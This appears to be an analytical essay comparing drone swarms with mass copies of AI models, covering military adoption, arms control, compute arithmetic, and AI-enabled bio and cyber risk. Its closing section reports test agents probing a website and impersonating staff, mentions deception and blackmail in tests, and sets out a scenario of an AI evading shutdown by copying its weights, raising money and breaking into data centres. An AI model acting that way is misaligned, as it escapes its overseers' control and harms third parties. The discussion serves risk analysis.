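If the contest is over adoption, who wins depends partly on the obstacles to adoption. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts these into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He illustrates the general difficulty with the Army's fitness test. Work on a replacement began in 2013, and the Army settled on one in 2025.

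These technical problems make it hard to build cheap drones that can operate alone. The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models are too slow for combat decisions. Better navigation needs more sensors, which add weight, power use and cost. A large drone can carry the extra equipment, but a small expendable one can't, so for now the drones that would be best at operating alone are also the most expensive to lose.

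To build autonomous drones in bulk, the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components, and Steckler writes that these don't exist yet. China can therefore withhold drone parts much as the United States can withhold chips, and a ranking based on data, compute, talent and institutions would miss this leverage. Steckler expects a total war with China to remove most of the cultural and bureaucratic obstacles. But the war wouldn't immediately produce the missing factories, and once it had started, it might be too late to redesign units, training and supply around the drones. Gross agrees that a crisis may finally force change, and that the response would depend on what the country had built beforehand.

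Drones can improve quickly without a war. In the Pentagon's first drone contest, early in 2026, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, later that year, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. But the contests test drones and their makers, not how well an army reorganises to use them, which is the slower part of adoption. Scharre's favourite example of this slowness is the US Air Force, whose drone pilots wear flight suits even though they sit in a cockpit on the ground.

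### Whether governing weapons is practice for governing AI

Aguirre cares about autonomous weapons partly because of his estimate of what a drone massacre would cost, and partly because he thinks governing them is practice for governing AGI. In both cases rivals have reasons to race, governments and militaries get involved, secrecy hinders governance, and people may lose control of what they have built. The danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Although the arms race is only figurative for AGI, Aguirre expects both technologies to need the same kind of cooperation between hostile powers. That cooperation takes time to build, and most existing bodies that deal with AI exclude military questions to make agreement easier.

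Aguirre and Scharre disagree less than it seems. Aguirre calls the weapons race a literal arms race because it involves weapons, whereas Scharre wants to see abnormal military spending before he uses the term. By Scharre's test, the figurative arms race between technology companies may be the more intense one, since he says they are spending enormous amounts to outdo each other.

An agreement on weapons would be most useful as a precedent if it created things governments could reuse, such as working contacts between rival militaries or a shared understanding of human control. Presidents Biden and Xi made a small start by agreeing that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre proposes a deal on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. He would also consider banning autonomous weapons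 that target people, because soldiers can escape a weapon that targets tanks by leaving the tank but have no similar way to escape one that targets people.

The politics of autonomous weapons carry over less well to advanced AI. Aguirre considers these weapons the easiest place for a first success because most AI researchers oppose a race in them, the public dislikes them and no strong lobby wants them. Advanced AI, by contrast, has many willing customers and the backing of some very rich companies. Aguirre's claim is weaker now even for weapons, since 19 companies entered the Pentagon's second drone contest. Scharre considers a full ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because no major military power has supported one.

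Methods for inspecting autonomous weapons may not transfer to AGI. Scharre points out that inspectors can count missile silos, but autonomy depends on software, and no government will let a rival examine the software in its weapons. Training a frontier model takes a great many scarce chips, which inspectors could count. AGI may therefore be easier to police than autonomous weapons, at least until developers release the finished models for anyone to download. A treaty on autonomous weapons would give governments better practice at negotiating than at verifying compliance. If talks on such a treaty fail, that would be a bad sign for AGI but not a decisive one, because governments might fear AGI more.

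### Who gains

Ukraine's campaign at sea is the best example of a weaker country gaining from affordable mass. Scharre says that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives, sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions, and basically neutralised the Black Sea Fleet. A navy also can't replace a warship nearly as fast as Ukraine can build boats. But this was mostly a success at denial, since boats like these can stop a stronger navy from using the sea but don't give Ukraine a navy of its own. Ukraine is also a large country with an arms industry and powerful friends, so its success is poor evidence about what a small armed group could do.

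Scharre thinks AI could make wars either more or less likely. Governments can count each other's ships and aircraft, but they can't easily tell whose swarming software is better, and wars can start when two sides disagree about who would win. On the other hand, drones and satellites make it harder to mass troops for a surprise attack.

The argument that AI will return power to the largest states usually starts from compute. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a newsletter article, instead argues that a language model small enough to run on a drone is cheap but only as good as the information it gets, and that the United States and China have far more satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply that information. Maven alone had 179 live data feeds in 2024. This argument is plausible for hunting mobile launchers deep inside another country, but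 much weaker for attacks on a power station, which doesn't move, or for a country whose allies share intelligence with it.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a stronger argument from compute in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In his account, the advantage comes from data centres, where AI would design the drones, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam. He thinks that only a country with comparably powerful AI could keep up, and that the leader might pull further ahead by using each generation of AI to build the next. If he is right, the $150 module would no longer be an equaliser. But factories would still have to build the drones, and China is strong in manufacturing. Steckler's evidence also suggests that militaries absorb new technology slowly. Amodei has an interest in this argument, because Anthropic supplies AI to US defence and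 intelligence agencies and the ban he wants on chip sales to China would hold back its competitors there.

Amodei's darkest warning is about power inside a country. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. He fears that democracies could misuse them too, with too few "fingers on the button". The number of drones each operator can control matters a lot. If each controls 100, a million drones need 10,000 operators, and a good many of them might refuse to fire on a crowd. If each controls 100,000, the same force needs only ten operators.

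Scharre accepts the direction of this argument but is unsure how large the effect would be. Regimes have fallen because soldiers wouldn't shoot protesters, and he can imagine that some of the communist governments that collapsed in 1989 would have lasted longer with autonomous weapons. He is more doubtful that one person or a small group could seize a country this way, and asks how exactly it would work. He thinks it would probably take armed forces far more automated than today's. He worries more about someone gaining control of large companies, or of the AI systems that people rely on for information.

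The crews who load, repair and supply a drone army could also refuse, which supports his caution. But a mechanic's refusal takes days or weeks to have an effect, and a massacre can be over in an afternoon. Slow adoption also gives some protection. An army that takes 12 years to change its fitness test won't soon put all its weapons under the control of ten people.

Aguirre sees a dilemma in designing the weapons to refuse illegal orders. A weapon that can disobey its commander might also disobey when the commander is right, but one that can't disobey removes a barrier that human soldiers have sometimes provided by refusing such orders. Amodei would rely on oversight from outside the machine, which might involve branches of government other than the executive. That could work in a democracy whose courts and legislature are still independent, but it wouldn't protect people who already live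 under a dictator.

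## Copies of AI models compared with fleets of drones

An AI model that works entirely through computers seems easier to field in large numbers than a drone army, because it doesn't need factories to build it or crews to load and repair it. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy the file for almost nothing. Scharre's point about marginal cost therefore applies even better to models than to drones, except that every running copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it works.

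### What a copy costs

The number of copies that can run at the same time is at most

copies = available compute / compute per copy.

A drone destroys itself when it hits its target, but the chip running a model copy can start another task a second after finishing one. Compute is therefore more like a factory that produces work every hour than a stock of ammunition.

Copies of an AI model are easier to replace than any weapon. If a copy crashes or someone deletes it, another can take its place within minutes as long as the weights and chips survive. By Benitez's standard, this is an extreme form of affordable mass. But the copies depend on shared hardware. A cloud company that closes a customer's account stops all of that customer's copies at once, which nobody can do to 10,000 autonomous drones spread along a front. Lost chips also take far longer to replace than lost copies, because so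 few plants can make them.

Developing the model is the expensive part. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to about $4.3 billion in three years.

Running a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year. A later report by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), puts the fall at 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, which is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. A task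 that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years at the slowest of these rates and about $6 at the fastest. People who always want the best model save much less, because much of the progress on hard benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

### A country's worth of copies

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is the best-known forecast that depends on these numbers. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The compute that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027.

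Simple arithmetic suggests how millions of copies of a model could run at once. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about two. The machines that trained a model could therefore process about three times as many tokens in the same time by running it. Suppose a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same machines could then process about 10 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies at ten tokens a second each. These round numbers are invented, and the estimate is probably too high because memory limits usually make chips less efficient at running models than at training them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario, describes a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, at 50 times human speed,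 on 6 percent of its compute.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once from the supply of a special kind of fast memory, which is the bottleneck in making AI chips. They took the projected shipments of that memory for 2025 to 2027, worked out how many top-end chips it could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is roughly 30 to 170 million agents using the best models, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week, so 170 million agents would work as many hours as about 700 million full-time workers. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

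Amodei's 50 million is thus achievable as a headcount. However, Li and Bye's figure covers three years of the whole industry's hardware, which many companies will share, and it counts working hours without accounting for the quality of the work. Such counts also depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's compute in late 2025 was equivalent to about 7 million workers, whereas dividing that compute by an estimate of the compute a human brain uses gives about 100,000.

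It's also unclear how much of this capacity will be spare. Li and Bye think there could be a glut of agents if demand is lower than expected. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents is growing nearly twice as fast as raw compute, but Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens still seems to be growing much faster than supply. If Sevilla is right, anyone who wants a million copies for an attack will have to outbid paying customers or steal the compute.

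### When more copies help

In battles that fit Lanchester's square law, extra drones have a clear value. The value of extra copies of an AI model varies by task, from very high to almost zero.

As an illustration, suppose that one attempt at a hard task succeeds 2 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which is about 87 percent for 100 attempts. But if the copies are identical and all fail for the same reason, the hundredth attempt adds nothing and the chance stays near 2 percent. Real copies probably fall somewhere between these cases. Different instructions and some randomness make them try different things, but they all have the same gaps in what they learned.

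An example from Scharre's 80,000 Hours interview shows how dangerous shared gaps could be. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he told his superiors it was a malfunction. Scharre argues that a machine would have simply followed its programming. A hundred copies of that machine would all have given the same answer, so their agreement would not have been independent confirmation.

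Even independent attempts are of limited use if nobody can tell which one worked. An attacker can test immediately whether a piece of code breaks into a computer, so 99 failures waste only compute if they don't alert the defender. Testing each suggestion for a laboratory procedure, however, may take weeks of physical work.

Some work also has to happen in order, and a report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that this could hold back even millions of automated AI researchers. If a share s of a project can't be split up, n copies speed it up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n). When s is 10 percent, ten copies finish 5.3 times faster than one, and a thousand copies finish only 9.9 times faster. This weakens the idea that a country of AI geniuses would produce research in proportion to its size, particularly in fields that depend on slow experiments.

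### Expertise without an expert

A person planning an attack may need only one good adviser, in which case limits on the number of AI copies hardly matter. Choussat addresses this danger in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, arguing that AI will make some very lethal weapons cheaper to design while AI itself keeps getting cheaper. How much AI helps an attacker depends on what currently makes a weapon hard to get. Free expert advice wouldn't remove the cost of enriching uranium, so nuclear weapons would stay expensive. Biological, chemical and cyber weapons depend much more on knowing what to do.

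Choussat's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed because its members didn't understand the organisms they were growing. Its sarin was impure, and the attack killed fourteen people. Choussat thinks expert help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That is a guess about a single group, but the case shows that money couldn't make up for missing expertise.

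Scharre also worries more about biological and cyber weapons than about drones, and the replacement rate is a good reason to agree with him. Somebody has to build every drone, whereas malicious software and contagious diseases copy themselves, so an attacker who succeeds once doesn't need a factory to make more.

Keeping capable models away from attackers gets harder once developers publish the weights, because nobody can recall them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Restricting a frontier model therefore gives some time to prepare. A single graphics card can't run a large number of agents, though, so open weights spread expertise more widely than they spread mass. This limit matters less for biological attacks, where advice from one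 model might be enough, than for a hacking campaign against thousands of targets.

Amodei also argues that someone able to start a pandemic today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, so people with the ability rarely want to do it. A model that can guide an unstable person through the whole process would give that ability to someone who may want to use it. He writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

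One trial provides evidence to the contrary. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test because much of the difficulty is in the physical handling. But 153 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Amodei is also particularly worried about people with some scientific training, who may get more from the same advice than novices do. Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. The result is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do for beginners now, though it gives good reason to doubt that AI had already turned them into capable biologists by then.

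Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that most disturbed individuals might not have the patience to finish a process that takes months, even with guidance. A disease can also infect the attacker, and it spreads indiscriminately. He still considers this weak protection, because committed terrorists do plan for a long time and one success could kill millions. Companies can add filters that block dangerous answers, at close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, but someone who has downloaded open weights can leave the filters out. Governments could add another obstacle by requiring firms that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for, which US federal law didn't do when Amodei wrote.

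Defenders are also at a disadvantage in biology, because an infection spreads without help while detection, vaccines and treatment all require people to organise quickly. The cost exchange is close to the worst case for defenders, since one release could force a nationwide response.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Scharre thinks AI could favour either side in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI makes it easier to look for one. But defenders can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every computer that installs it. Defence against drones lacks this advantage because each city needs its own systems.

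Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled the problem in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and concluded that extra investment in finding software flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. If defenders fix a share q of the flaws they find before anyone attacks, the attacker is left with

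100 × p × (1 − q × p)

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 6% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 85 |
| 99% | 1 | 93 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks halfway as searching improves, then almost disappears. If they fix only a small share, better searching keeps helping the attacker. Identical models may even be an advantage for defenders, because a defender using the attacker's model will tend to find the same flaws.

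In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found it more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Ho and colleagues compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, they judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at turning flaws into working attacks, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding flaws because spending on the search had also risen.

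Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 serious findings they checked, or 91 percent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 1,596 flaws disclosed to the people who maintain the software and 97 fixed by early June, which gives the 6 percent in the table. Many of those reports were only weeks old, so the final share should be much higher. Still, Anthropic says that the limit is now on checking, disclosing and patching flaws. Benitez describes the same problem for weapons, with production as the limit instead of repairs.

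Public disclosures show a similar pattern. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed roughly 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in the highest month before Mythos. Epoch AI (2026) later revised that earlier record up from about 440 to 490 and cautioned that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

So far, the public seems to have fared better than the patching figures would suggest. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But polls of ordinary adults could easily miss attacks on companies and governments. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 80 AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. AI reportedly carried out some of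 the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The database includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so some of the growth may come from increased attention.

Amodei is more hopeful about cybersecurity than about biology. He thinks that with enough investment, defence could keep up with attacks, and that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks. The Mythos evidence supports him on finding flaws but not yet on fixing them, especially in old, unmaintained systems, where Choussat expects attackers to have the clearest advantage.

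### Copies that don't serve their owner

Military planners worry that drones will crash, miss or lose contact, but they assume that a working drone adds to its owner's strength. Much of the concern about AI is that this may not be true of a working agent. In October 2026, agents that an outside company was running in a test of AI behaviour probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that they reached no private data. The agents did little harm, but they did it to an organisation that wasn't running the test.

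Large numbers make unreliable agents more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 days of work. A company with 100 agents would have an incident about once every three years, while a world with 100 million agents would have a thousand every day. That assumes the failures are independent. If they come from a flaw that all the copies share, there might be no incidents for years and then a great many at once. A military commander can lose a tenth of a drone swarm and still win, but an owner whose AI copies all start pursuing the wrong goal loses all of them and may have to fight them.

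Amodei and Choussat disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make it do so, and thinks people who make that argument put too much trust in tidy theories. But he thinks some strange behaviour seen in tests, such as deception and blackmail, could become persistent and destructive in more capable models. Choussat is more pessimistic, and expects a superintelligent AI with almost any goal to see advantages in avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. It might send copies of its weights to other servers, raise money and break into data centres, until nobody could track down every copy.

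Runaway copies of an AI model would replace their own losses without needing a factory or anyone's permission, which no drone can do. They would still need compute. A frontier model runs on expensive specialised chips, so a runaway copy would have to pay for computing time or steal it without the owner noticing. This limit is strongest for the newest models. It weakens as the price of running an equally capable model falls, because the same amount of stolen compute can then support more copies.
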